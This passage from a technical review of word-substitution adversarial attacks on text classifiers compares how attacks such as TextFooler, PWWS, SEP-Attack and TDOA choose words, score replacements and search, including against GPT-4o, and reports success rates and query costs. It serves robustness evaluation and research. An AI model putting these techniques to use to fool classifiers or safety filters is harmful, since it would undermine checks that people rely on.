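With 50 substitutes per word, the maximum that TextFooler takes from its vectors, the same ten words give about 119 quadrillion texts.

Filters reduce the number just as quickly. If they reject four of the five substitutes for every word, 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 texts remain. Limiting how many words can change also reduces the number greatly. With five substitutes per word and at most two changes, there are 1,175 texts, of which 10 × 5 = 50 have one change and 45 × 25 = 1,125 have two. Real words have different numbers of substitutes, so the general formula multiplies (T_i + 1) over all positions i and then subtracts 1.

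Work on proofs of robustness uses the same construction. *S-GBT* (2026) defines the allowed texts as every combination of the original words and their nearest neighbours in a vector space. A proof for this set doesn't cover replacement words found only through WordNet or BERT.

### Exchanging only the source

Few experiments isolate the effect of the source by keeping the ranking, the filters and the search method the same. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) is mainly about how to choose positions, but it includes such a comparison in an appendix. The comparison used 1,000 long film reviews, attacked once with WordNet synonyms and once with up to five BERT predictions for the hidden word. The target was apparently DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, since the WordNet results match those for DistilBERT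 elsewhere in the paper. Neither version of the attack had a filter on meaning.

With positions ranked by deletion and no limit on changed words, the WordNet and BERT versions both succeeded on 99% of reviews, needing 425 and 422 queries per success respectively. Neither source could do much better than the other at that success rate, so the runs with a limit are more informative. The success rates were 56% and 55% with at most 15 changed words, and both were 18% with at most three. Belde and colleagues conclude that BERT brought no significant improvement.

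The results for the two sources are suspiciously similar. The appendix covers 12 cases, combining four ways of choosing positions with three limits on changed words. Accuracy under attack was the same for both sources to a tenth of a percentage point in ten cases, and differed by a tenth of a point, or one review in 1,000, in the other two. Two different lists of words should produce more variation. The paper's pseudocode for two other attacks accepts a choice of source but always calls the WordNet routine. The same thing may have happened here, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

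Yoo and Qi (2021) provide better evidence in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. They built an attack called A2T, which takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and a variant called A2T-MLM, which takes candidates from BERT. Both rank word positions by gradient, require the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and measure sentence similarity with the same encoder. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, a related model trained differently. The table shows attack success rates on up to 1,000 test inputs.

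| Data | BERT target, synonym vectors | BERT target, masked model | RoBERTa target, synonym vectors | RoBERTa target, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 42.9% | 76.6% | 34.3% | 81.5% |
| Film-review sentences | 20.9% | 37.7% | 18.6% | 40.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% | 47.1% | 19.9% | 53.2% |
| Textual entailment | 53.3% | 77.9% | 48.4% | 78.6% |

Using the masked model raised the success rate by 17 to 47 percentage points, though a filter may account for some of the increase. Yoo and Qi list the same constraints for both versions, but Chiang and Lee's description of A2T includes a minimum word similarity of 0.8. If only the synonym version applied this minimum, the comparison overstates the effect of the source.

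The source also changed which target looked more robust. Attacks succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT on all four datasets when the candidates were synonyms, and the reverse was true on all four when the candidates came from the masked model. Yoo and Qi suspect that the masked model's replacements often changed the text's correct label. In those cases, the evaluation counts a capable classifier as fooled when it gives the new correct label, and a weaker one as robust when it keeps the old label.

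They didn't check this with human readers, but their training results are consistent with it. They trained copies of each target model on attacked texts that kept the original labels. If an attack changes the correct label, the model learns a wrong answer from that text. Training on texts from the masked model lowered clean accuracy in all eight combinations of target and dataset, while training on texts from the synonym version raised it in six.

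The training also protected mainly against the source of replacement words it had used. On textual entailment, training BERT with synonym attacks cut the success rate of those attacks from 53.3% to 15.6%, but attacks using the masked model only fell from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training with masked-model attacks cut their success rate to 37.1%, but synonym attacks only fell from 53.3% to 47.2%. An evaluator who tested the synonym-trained model only with synonyms would greatly overestimate its robustness to other replacements.

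TextFooler and BAE both rank positions by deletion and use the same sentence encoder, but BAE's sentence filter is stricter. Yoo and Qi ran both attacks on the same BERT classifiers. TextFooler, the synonym attack, had a success rate between 18 and 39 points higher than BAE's across the four datasets, the opposite of the result for A2T. BAE's stricter filter could explain much of this difference, so the comparison doesn't show that synonyms are the stronger source.

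The same problem affects Belde and colleagues' comparison of PWWS and CLARE. Against DistilBERT on news topics, PWWS succeeded on 62% of inputs using synonyms from WordNet, while CLARE succeeded on 97% using replacements from a masked model. CLARE's sentence-similarity filter, which PWWS lacks, should have put it at a disadvantage. But CLARE also searches differently and used 8,113 queries per success, compared with 338 for PWWS, so some of its lead may come from trying far more texts.

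## How does an attack score positions and candidate words?

Attacks use most of their queries to rank positions and score candidate words. A position can score high even when its candidates score low, because a word may strongly affect the target model's output and still have no replacement that would cause an error.

### Ranking positions

Yoo and colleagues compared four rankings and used random order as a control. In the table, F_y is the probability of the correct label, and the text has W words, each with T valid replacements.

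| Ranking | Importance of word i | Cost before the first replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i) | W queries |
| Unknown word | F_y(x) − F_y(x with a placeholder for unknown words in position i) | W queries |
| PWWS | The unknown-word importance, multiplied by the largest drop in F_y that any replacement for word i achieves | W + W × T queries |
| Gradient norm | The size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the vector of word i | One forward and one backward pass |
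| Random | None | Nothing |

For an illustrative review of 150 words with ten valid replacements each, deletion takes 150 queries and PWWS takes 1,650.

Real attacks show the same pattern. Against a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 189 queries per review with deletion, 187 with the placeholder, 259 with PWWS, 55 with gradients and 61 with random order. Deletion used 134 more queries than gradients, roughly the number needed to test every word once, since Yelp reviews average about 150 words. When the replacements came from HowNet, which left many more candidates to test, deletion rose to 364 queries and PWWS to 1,300. PWWS tests every candidate before it replaces anything, whereas an attack that ranks by deletion tests candidates only until it succeeds. The extra queries improved success by varying amounts,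 and in some of these settings random order did almost as well as deletion.

Gradients also save time. When Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 long film reviews, the attack took 17,268 seconds with its original deletion ranking and 8,760 seconds with a gradient ranking.

Scoring words by the norm of the gradient requires white-box access. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, but replacing the word moves the vector a long way, to one of a few fixed points. The norm also ignores the gradient's direction, so a word gets the same importance whether its available replacements would make the model more or less confident.

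Deleting a word can also distort the score, because it can change the meaning of the words around it. For example, deleting "never" from "never dull" leaves "dull", and the probability of a positive label drops sharply. No synonym of "never" would have that effect. Replacing the word with a placeholder shows that a word is missing, but few models have seen many sentences with placeholders in training.

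### A sentence on which two rankings disagree

Suppose a classifier labels "A superb and moving drama" positive with probability 0.95. The table ranks its three content words by the unknown-word method and by PWWS. All numbers are illustrative.

| Word | Probability with placeholder | Unknown-word importance | Best replacement | Probability with it | Drop | PWWS importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
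| superb | 0.70 | 0.25 | excellent | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| moving | 0.83 | 0.12 | affecting | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| drama | 0.91 | 0.04 | play | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The unknown-word ranking starts with "superb" and PWWS starts with "moving". The classifier relies most on "superb", but its synonyms are also strong praise, so replacing it lowers the probability by only 0.02. An attack that starts there uses queries, and possibly one of its permitted changes, for that small drop. PWWS avoids this by also scoring how much the available replacements lower the probability. If each word has four valid replacements, PWWS needs 15 queries to rank these three words, while the unknown-word ranking needs three.

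PWWS ranks "superb" ahead of "drama" because it multiplies the two numbers, even though the best replacement for "drama" lowers the probability five times as much. Ranking by the drop alone would put "drama" second. Even that order might change, because all the drops are measured on the original sentence and can differ once "affecting" is in place.

### Splitting the text instead of testing every word

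A word-by-word ranking tests many words that the attack never replaces. BinarySelect, a 2025 method, removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the probability more, and splits it again until one word is left. In a 200-word text, it finds a word in eight rounds of two queries each, or 16 queries, compared with 200 for deleting one word at a time.

But deletion ranks every word with its 200 queries, while BinarySelect has to search again for each additional word. BinarySelect can also miss an influential word if other words in the same half cancel its effect. Belde and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their hybrid splits the text into two, three or six parts, continues with the most influential part, and switches to testing single words once that part is shorter than 10% of the text. A sentence-level version makes the first split at sentence boundaries,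 so that no sentence loses half its words.

On long film reviews with DistilBERT as the target, the results were as follows.

| Selection method | Success rate | Queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 99% | 425 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% |
| Hybrid, three parts | 98% | 392 | 8% |
| Sentence-level hybrid, three parts | 98% | 362 | 9% |

BinarySelect needed more queries than testing every word, probably because it had to repeat its search so often. The reviews average 215 words, so changing 7 to 9% of them means finding 15 to 19 words.

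The sentence-level hybrid used 63 fewer queries than the word-by-word ranking, a saving of about 15%. Belde and colleagues report a saving of up to 25.82% and give the example of a drop from 484 queries to 362. That drop is 25.2%, and it is measured against BinarySelect, which needed more queries than the other existing method, the word-by-word ranking.

The reduction in queries compared with word-by-word ranking also depends on the target model and the text. Against GPT-2 on the same reviews, the sentence-level hybrid with six parts cut queries from 593 to 428, or 28%. Against Llama 3, every version of the sentence-level hybrid needed more queries than word-by-word ranking (436 to 459, compared with 430). On news items of about 43 words, attacks on DistilBERT took 160 to 172 queries with the sentence-level hybrid, 153 with word-by-word ranking, and 138 with the ordinary three-part hybrid.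 Short news items have few sentences, so splitting at sentence boundaries doesn't narrow the search much.

All these averages exclude failed attacks. This makes little difference for the film reviews, where nearly every attack succeeded. It matters more for the news items, where about a quarter of the attacks on DistilBERT failed, because a failed attack typically goes through the whole text before stopping.

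### How well do rankings find the words that attacks change?

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, were building a detector for attacked texts and wanted to know which ranking would put the changed words near the top. They used texts that TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug had successfully altered, and ranked the words in each by gradient, by attention rollout (which traces how much attention reaches each word through the model's layers), by Grad-SAM (which multiplies attention by its gradient), and at random. The target models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another model of the same family.

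They graded the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its usual form, a changed word at rank r adds 1 / log₂(r + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. If a text has one changed word, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5.

Gradients did best overall, with NDCG above 0.7 for TextFooler's changes to news items when the target was RoBERTa. In Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, over 80% of the changed words were among the top 20 by gradient. Attention did much worse than gradients on word substitutions but came close on DeepWordBug's misspellings. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages gradients over several intermediate inputs. Increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 100 made it seven times slower and raised NDCG only from 0.640 to 0.645.

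In reviews with more changed words, the share of those words that attention ranked in the top 20 fell below 40%. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the number of changed words, but the share fell similarly for random order, where the chance that any given changed word lands in the top 20 doesn't depend on how many were changed. Text length is a likelier cause of at least part of the decline, because attacks change more words in longer texts, and the top 20 words are a smaller share of a longer text. The number of changed words also matters once it exceeds 20, because the top 20 can't hold them all.

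These results are encouraging for an attacker, but indirect. The experiment ranked words after the attack had changed them, while an attacker has to rank the original words and guess which of them have useful replacements. A replacement chosen because it pushed the model towards an error may well have a larger gradient than the word it replaced. Tuck and Verma also didn't test deletion, the ranking method most black-box attacks use, so their results don't show whether gradients find influential words better than it does.

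### Comparing candidates

Once an attack has picked a position, it usually compares candidates by 1 − F_y(x′). An alternative is the margin between the correct label and its strongest rival:

margin(x′) = F_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of F_k(x′).

The attack prefers the candidate with the smallest margin, and it has succeeded once the margin is negative.

With two labels, the rival's probability is 1 − F_y, so the margin equals 2F_y − 1 and both scores put candidates in the same order. With more labels, the two orders can differ. Suppose a classifier sorts news into four topics and the correct topic is business. The probabilities are illustrative.

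| | Business | Technology | World | Sport | 1 − F_y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Candidate B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The usual score ranks B higher because B takes more probability away from the correct label. The margin ranks A higher because a further shift of just over 0.01 from business to technology would produce an error, whereas B spreads the lost probability over three wrong labels, none of which is close to being predicted. The two scores can disagree because F_y alone doesn't determine the predicted label. With K labels, the model must be right if F_y is above 1/2 and wrong if F_y is below 1/K, but between these limits the outcome depends on the probability of the most likely wrong label. The margin suits an attack that has almost run out of permitted changes. If many changes remain, B may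 be the better starting point.

**Saturated probabilities** cause trouble for both scores. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and with two labels F_y depends only on the correct label's lead:

F_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

Suppose one candidate leaves a lead of 12 and another reduces it to 10. The second is closer to an error, but the probabilities are 0.999994 and 0.999955. If the target's interface rounds to four decimal places, both candidates have a score of 0 and a margin of 1, so the attack can't rank one above the other. Deletion rankings can also fail this way. If no single deletion changes the rounded probability, every word has an importance of zero, and the attack follows whatever order the software uses for ties.

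Without rounding, saturation makes the differences tiny but, with two labels, doesn't change the order. An attacker who sees the rival's probability F_k can also recover the lead as log(F_y / F_k), even when 1 − F_y rounds to 0. In single-precision arithmetic, F_y becomes exactly 1 at a lead of about 17, but F_k can still be stored accurately. Saturation also preserves gradient rankings fairly well. With two labels, the gradient for every word contains the same factor, 1 − F_y, so saturation shrinks all the importances in proportion.

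### When the target returns only a label

If the target model returns no probabilities, the score of a changed text is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so ranking words by the effect of deleting them would give almost every word the same importance.

An attacker can recover some of the missing information by sending more queries. To estimate how much a word matters, the attack makes many randomly altered versions of the text, some with the word and some without it, and compares how often the label changes. LimeAttack fits a simple local model to the labels returned for such versions. These estimates are noisy. With 25 versions and a true error rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. Giving each word of a 200-word review its own 25 versions would take 5,000 queries.

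Other label-only attacks begin with a heavily changed text that the model already gets wrong, then restore original words as long as the label stays wrong. Near the boundary between two labels, small changes flip the label, so each query there is more informative. LeapAttack uses random sampling to estimate where this boundary lies.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, ran several existing attacks against a DistilBERT classifier with five sentiment labels. Five attacks that see only the predicted label succeeded on 17 to 43% of texts. One of these, LeapAttack, reached 41% with 54 queries. Two attacks that use probabilities did better with fewer queries: BAE succeeded on 53% of texts with 24 queries, and DeepWordBug on 57% with 28. The attacks also differ in what they change, so only part of the gap is due to the missing probabilities.

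### Surrogate models as scorers

An attacker who can't get useful scores from the target can compute them on a surrogate model. Queries to the surrogate don't count against the query budget, and the attacker can see its probabilities and gradients. But the scores come from a different model, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence about the target's robustness.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, try to reduce this drawback by combining four surrogates. To attack BERT, for example, they use ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The score of a text is a weighted sum of the four margins:

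δ(x′) = Σ_n w_n × margin_n(x′),

where margin_n is the margin on surrogate n and w_n is its weight. A low δ means that the surrogates together are close to an error. If one surrogate is saturated, its margin stays near 1 for every candidate, and the less confident surrogates decide the order.

The attacker can't know which surrogates resemble the target most. SEP-Attack therefore generates random sets of weights, selects four sets that differ strongly from one another, and runs the same procedure for each:

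1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how low δ falls.
2. It replaces words in that order with the synonyms that lower δ most, and deliberately goes past the permitted distance from the original, to 0.20 instead of 0.15.
3. It restores original words one at a time, always choosing the restoration that leaves δ lowest, until the text is back within the limit.

SEP-Attack runs ten rounds for each set of weights to build a pool of candidates. It then makes small synonym changes to each candidate and averages δ over the results, assuming that a text is more likely to fool an unfamiliar model if its close variants are also misleading. It sends the ten best candidates to the target model, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools it.

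Liu and colleagues criticise TextFooler because deleting a word changes its context and makes the importance estimate inaccurate. Their own ranking also uses deletion, and the third step is meant to correct the ranking's mistakes.

The table shows success rates against BERT on 500 texts per dataset. SEP-Attack could query the target 10 times per text, and the other attacks could query it 100 times.

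| Data | SEP-Attack | Best attack with 100 queries | TextFooler with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 70.2% | 63.1% | 47.1% |
| News topics | 58.8% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 45.4% | 7.1% |

SEP-Attack's lead is largest on long texts, where the limit of 100 queries hurts TextFooler most. TextFooler's deletion ranking needs one query per word, so on a typical long film review it would use all 100 queries before replacing a single word. The comparison shows that surrogates are useful when queries are scarce, but not how the attacks would compare if TextFooler could finish.

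The restoration step seems to contribute more than the choice of weights. On news topics, raising the temporary limit from 0.175 to 0.20 increased the success rate from 50.2% to 58.8%. Replacing the selected weights with random ones lowered the rate only to 57.3%, and leaving out the final selection of candidates lowered it to 58.4%. On Yelp reviews, the success rate without the final selection was 92.7%. The main results give 93.0% for the full attack, so the selection added 0.3 points if that figure is right. The paper's test of individual components gives 99.1% for the full attack, which would make the gain 6.4 points, but this may be a copying error because 99.1% is the figure for long film reviews.

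### When the set of labels changes

Surrogates usually have the same labels as the target. This is difficult when the target is a large language model, which may answer "happy" even if the prompt offered only "joy", "love", "anger" and a few others. Some classifiers also return several labels per text, and the number varies. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called TDOA for these cases.

TDOA first asks the target to label 50 texts. It turns each text and its labels into vectors, joins them, and sorts the results into three clusters. The clusters act as coarse labels, so "happy" and "joy" should end up in the same one. TDOA then trains a surrogate to predict the cluster from the text. For each text under attack, it picks the cluster whose texts are least similar on average, called the farthest label, and ranks words by

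P(farthest label | x without word i) − P(farthest label | x),

where both probabilities come from the surrogate. In the example "Mike hate this awful food", the farthest label starts at 0.06 and rises most when "hate" or "awful" is missing, so TDOA tries those two first. It scores candidates in the same way and replaces "hate" with "abhor", the synonym that raises the farthest label's probability most.

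For classifiers that can give a text several labels, Wang and colleagues measure success as the average share of the original labels that disappear. If a text labelled joy, surprise and love keeps only surprise, the attack scores two thirds. For language models, any change to the label counts as a success.

The table gives success rates on two datasets of texts labelled by emotion and sentiment. CE Attack, a label-only attack that prompts the language model for its confidence, used 12 to 17 queries per text.

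| Target and data | TDOA, one candidate | TDOA, five candidates | CE Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, emotions | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, sentiment | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1, emotions | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1, sentiment | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the first version as needing a single query per text. That count leaves out the 50 queries that label the surrogate's training texts, which add little per text if the attacker has thousands of texts to attack but a lot if there are only a few.

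Aiming at the farthest label raised the average success rate from 37.1% to 45.5% and lowered the similarity between original and changed texts from 0.978 to 0.969. Going from three clusters to four also produced more successes and larger changes in meaning.

It is less clear how much the surrogate has learned. With 50 texts, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, training consists of about six updates to a 12-layer model. Unless the model was pretrained, it would learn very little from these, and its scores might order the words no better than chance. A control that replaces words in random order with random synonyms would show whether the scores help. A second control would send the unchanged text to the language model twice. The model's label can vary between runs, and the paper's definition would count a change from "joy" to "happy" as a success.

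## How much do ranking and search matter when the rest is held fixed?

A search that scores more texts before settling on a change makes fewer bad choices but uses more queries. Published attacks rarely show whether the extra queries help, because researchers who proposed a new search method often changed the replacement words or the filters as well. Yoo and colleagues give the example of TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues compared with Alzantot's genetic attack even though the two attacks use different filters. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues therefore tested the search methods with everything else fixed.

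### Five search methods and their costs

**Full greedy search** tries every valid replacement at every position, keeps the changed text with the best candidate score, and starts again from there. With W words and T replacements for each, the first round takes W × T queries. The second takes (W − 1) × T, because no word may change twice. If the attack never succeeds, the total is

T × (W + (W − 1) + … + 1) = T × W(W + 1) / 2,

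which grows with the square of the text's length.

TextFooler uses greedy search with a position ranking. It works on one word at a time, so it needs at most W × T queries, plus those used for the ranking.

**Beam search** works like full greedy search but keeps the b best texts after each round instead of one. Suppose the only valid changes to "A superb and moving drama" are "excellent" for "superb", "affecting" for "moving" and "play" for "drama". Alone, these bring the probability of a positive label to 0.93, 0.65 and 0.85 (all numbers are illustrative). Greedy search keeps "affecting". Adding "play" gives 0.58 and adding "excellent" as well gives 0.55, so the attack fails. A beam of two also keeps the version with only "play". Adding "excellent" to that version brings the probability to 0.47, so the model mislabels the text as negative.

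**The genetic algorithm** maintains a population of p texts for up to g rounds. In each round, it combines pairs of texts, with better-scoring texts more likely to become parents. It then swaps one random word in each child for that word's best replacement.

**Particle swarm optimisation** also keeps p texts, but it scores every possible one-word change to each text before drawing one of those changes. It then mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the group.

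The table gives approximate maximums for an illustrative text of 20 words with five replacements each. Real attacks stop at the first success.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Maximum for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W × T | 120 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 1,050 |
| Beam of eight | b × W² × T | 7,700 |
| Genetic, 60 texts and 20 rounds | g × p × T | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts and 20 rounds | g × p × W × T | 120,000 |

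### The same methods in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers for both Yelp reviews and film-review sentences, and a BERT model for textual entailment. They used 500 film-review sentences and 1,000 inputs from each of the other datasets. They ran every search method against each of the five models in three search spaces, which gives 15 scenarios.

| Search space | Source of replacements | Filters besides part of speech |
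|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Counter-fitted word vectors | Word similarity and BERTScore, both at least 0.9 |
| HowNet | HowNet | BERTScore at least 0.9 |
| WordNet | WordNet | Sentence-encoder similarity at least 0.9 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors that BERT gives their words. The attacks did not change stopwords in any of the three spaces.

The next table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews with no limit on queries. The average number of queries per successful attack is in brackets.

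| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Ranked by PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
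| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranked by unknown word | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

The search space had a larger effect than the search method. Within each space, the best method's success rate was 17 to 24 percentage points higher than the worst's. Switching full greedy search from the embedding space to HowNet raised its success rate by 54 points.

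The search methods that used the most queries gained little over those that used fewer. Across the 15 scenarios, particle swarm optimisation had a success rate 1.2 points higher than beam search with a width of eight, and it used 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one extreme case. Nearly all of the gain came from the six Yelp scenarios, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 in the other nine. The genetic algorithm did better than beam search in only one scenario and used more queries in 11. PWWS had a success rate 2.5 points lower on average than full greedy search and used more queries in eight scenarios.

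Full greedy search came within about four points of beam search on Yelp. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement helps less when others are already in place. Greedy search tends to do well on such problems.

Success rates also don't measure how much of the text an attack changes. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully in the embedding space, deletion ranking changed 6.9% of the words, full greedy search 3.4%, and beam search 3.2%. A strict limit on changed words would probably widen the gap in success rate between ranked and full search.

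### When the order of positions matters

Against BERT on Yelp, ranking words by the unknown-word method instead of visiting them in random order raised the success rate by 20 points in the HowNet space (from 72.3% to 92.3%), but by only about three points in the embedding space. HowNet offers many more replacements, so an attack has more chances to change words that hardly affect the model.

The number of replacements can't be the whole explanation, though. Across the five combinations of model and dataset, deletion ranking beat random order by an average of 1.4 points in the embedding space, 9.1 in HowNet and 0.5 in WordNet. Attacks succeeded much more often in the WordNet space than in the embedding space, yet ranking mattered less in WordNet.

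The filters may account for some of this. BERTScore compares the changed text with the original, so every replacement uses up part of the permitted difference. An attack that starts with unimportant words may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones. WordNet replacements had to pass a different similarity test, which may have allowed more changes. Yoo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Applying the same filter to replacements from both sources could test it.

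Some of the gaps are also very small in absolute terms. In the embedding space, deletion ranking fooled BERT on 85 of the 500 film-review sentences, and random order fooled it on 88.

Gradient rankings were less reliable than deletion in the HowNet space. On textual entailment, attacks that ranked words by gradient succeeded on 68.4% of inputs, compared with 82.6% for random order. Across the 15 scenarios, gradient ranking never beat deletion by more than three points.

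### Limited budgets

The best method depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Yoo and colleagues measured success rates at budgets of up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for the other datasets. On Yelp and film-review sentences, the ranked methods had higher success rates at small budgets, but full greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, random order and gradients did better than deletion because deletion uses queries for ranking.

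On textual entailment, ranking often used more queries than it saved. In the embedding space, full greedy search needed 7 queries per success against BERT, while deletion ranking needed 22. There were so few valid replacements that an attack could try them all in fewer queries than it took to rank the words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranked greedy search for longer texts or when time is short.

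*PivotAttack* (2026) gives similar evidence for attacks limited to very few queries. Its attack uses only the model's output labels and first looks for "pivot words", a set of words to target before the rest. With 100 queries against an LSTM on Yelp, it succeeded on 16.8% of inputs. Choosing the pivot words at random lowered this to 13.7%, while ranking the remaining words at random lowered it only to 16.6%. With so few queries, success depended much more on the choice of pivot words than on the order of the others.

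If an attack has no limit on queries or changed words, the order in which it tries words mostly affects how many queries it needs. Belde and colleagues tried 12 ways of selecting words against DeBERTa on long film reviews, always replacing them with WordNet synonyms. All 12 succeeded on 70 or 71% of reviews, but the average number of queries ranged from 295 to 447. Against GPT-2, success ranged from 69 to 99%. The 69% came from a combination of two selection methods that each reached at least 98% on their own, so it may be due to an error in that run.

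### When random choices are nearly as good

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) set out to adapt an optimisation method from image attacks to text. It hardly improved on existing methods, so they tested how well an attack could do with almost no search.

Berger and colleagues attacked BERT on film-review sentences and textual entailment, with replacements from counter-fitted vectors. Their simplest attack visits the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each, and keeps it if the candidate score improves. A second version, repeated random sampling, goes back over the same words until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of tries. They ran each version seven times and averaged the results.

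The table gives success rates on film-review sentences, with queries in brackets. The thresholds apply to both word similarity and BERTScore. Without filters, the attacks could replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours.

| Search method | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | No filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of eight | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100.0% (2,504) |
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35) | 84.6% (209) | 100.0% (1,112) |
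| Deletion ranking, best replacement | 17.0% (30) | 78.8% (68) | 99.8% (148) |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8% (13) | 76.7% (55) | 99.6% (173) |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Random order, random replacement | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |

At the strictest threshold, repeated random sampling did about as well as deletion ranking because there were few replacements to search. Across the 65,713 words in the table of vectors, a word has an average of 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words (0.72 / 2.63) have any. The other filters remove still more. These averages weight rare and common words equally, so an actual sentence may offer more or fewer replacements, but full greedy search needed only 35 queries per success, which also suggests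 that there were few to try. Many inputs therefore have no replacement that misleads the model, and when one exists, even a crude search often finds it.

Without filters, so many texts are misleading that almost any method finds one. Differences between search methods are therefore hard to see at either extreme. At 0.7, full greedy search beat repeated random sampling by about 21 points, and beam search beat random sampling by 26.

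In the experiments at 0.7, comparing candidate words contributed far more than deciding which position to attack first. An attack that visits words in random order succeeded on 33.6% of sentences with random replacements and 76.7% with the best replacement for each word. Ranking the words by deletion added two points, and searching all positions in every round added six more. On textual entailment, the same four attacks succeeded on 47.3%, 87.3%, 88.4% and 89.1% of inputs.

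Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Their results support the claim about constraints well, at least for the embedding space with a threshold of 0.9. But they overstate their results when they call random selection roughly as good as beam search. A single random pass succeeded about half as often as beam search. Repeated sampling came closer, but it searched a larger space because, unlike the other methods, it could change the same word several times.

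The evidence that the tasks are too easy is weaker. It comes mainly from the high success rates without filters, where nothing ensures that the changed text still has the same correct label. Repeated random sampling needed 16 queries in this setting, compared with 1,112 for full greedy search, but it changed far more of the words (37.5% versus 9.2%). A limit on changed words would rule out many of random sampling's successes.

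A threshold that is too strict for comparing search methods may still suit a robustness evaluation. Yoo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 because earlier work by Morris and colleagues indicated that high thresholds keep the meaning closer to the original. If only strict filters preserve meaning, an evaluator may have little reason to use an elaborate search.

### How to isolate one component

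To compare two search methods fairly, an experimenter has to hold several things constant and add a baseline:

- **Search space.** Both methods need the same replacements and thresholds, and the same rule on changing a word twice. They also need to compare texts with the same reference, and a genetic or particle swarm attack has to check the constraints after combining texts.
- **Target and inputs.** Both attacks should run on the same copy of the model and the same texts.
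- **Query budget.** The experimenter should count cached queries and failed attacks in the same way for both, and preferably report success at several budgets.
- **Random baseline.** Random order tests the value of the ranking. Random replacements test the value of comparing candidates.
- **Repeated runs.** Any method that makes random choices needs several runs, and the results should include the spread.

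An experimenter can test a ranking or a source of replacements by changing that component and keeping the search method fixed. Testing all four combinations of two options for one component and two for another shows whether the components' effects depend on each other. Morris and colleagues compared search methods and constraints this way.

Running both attacks on the same inputs also makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. Let b be the number of inputs that only the first attack turns into errors, c the number that only the second does, and N the number of inputs. The difference in success rates is (b − c) / N, and when it is small, its standard error is roughly

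√(b + c) / N.

Suppose b = 20, c = 14 and N = 500. The first attack leads by 1.2 percentage points, but the standard error is also about 1.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. This formula accounts only for variation from the choice of inputs. Random choices inside the attacks add more, so the experimenter also needs repeated runs.

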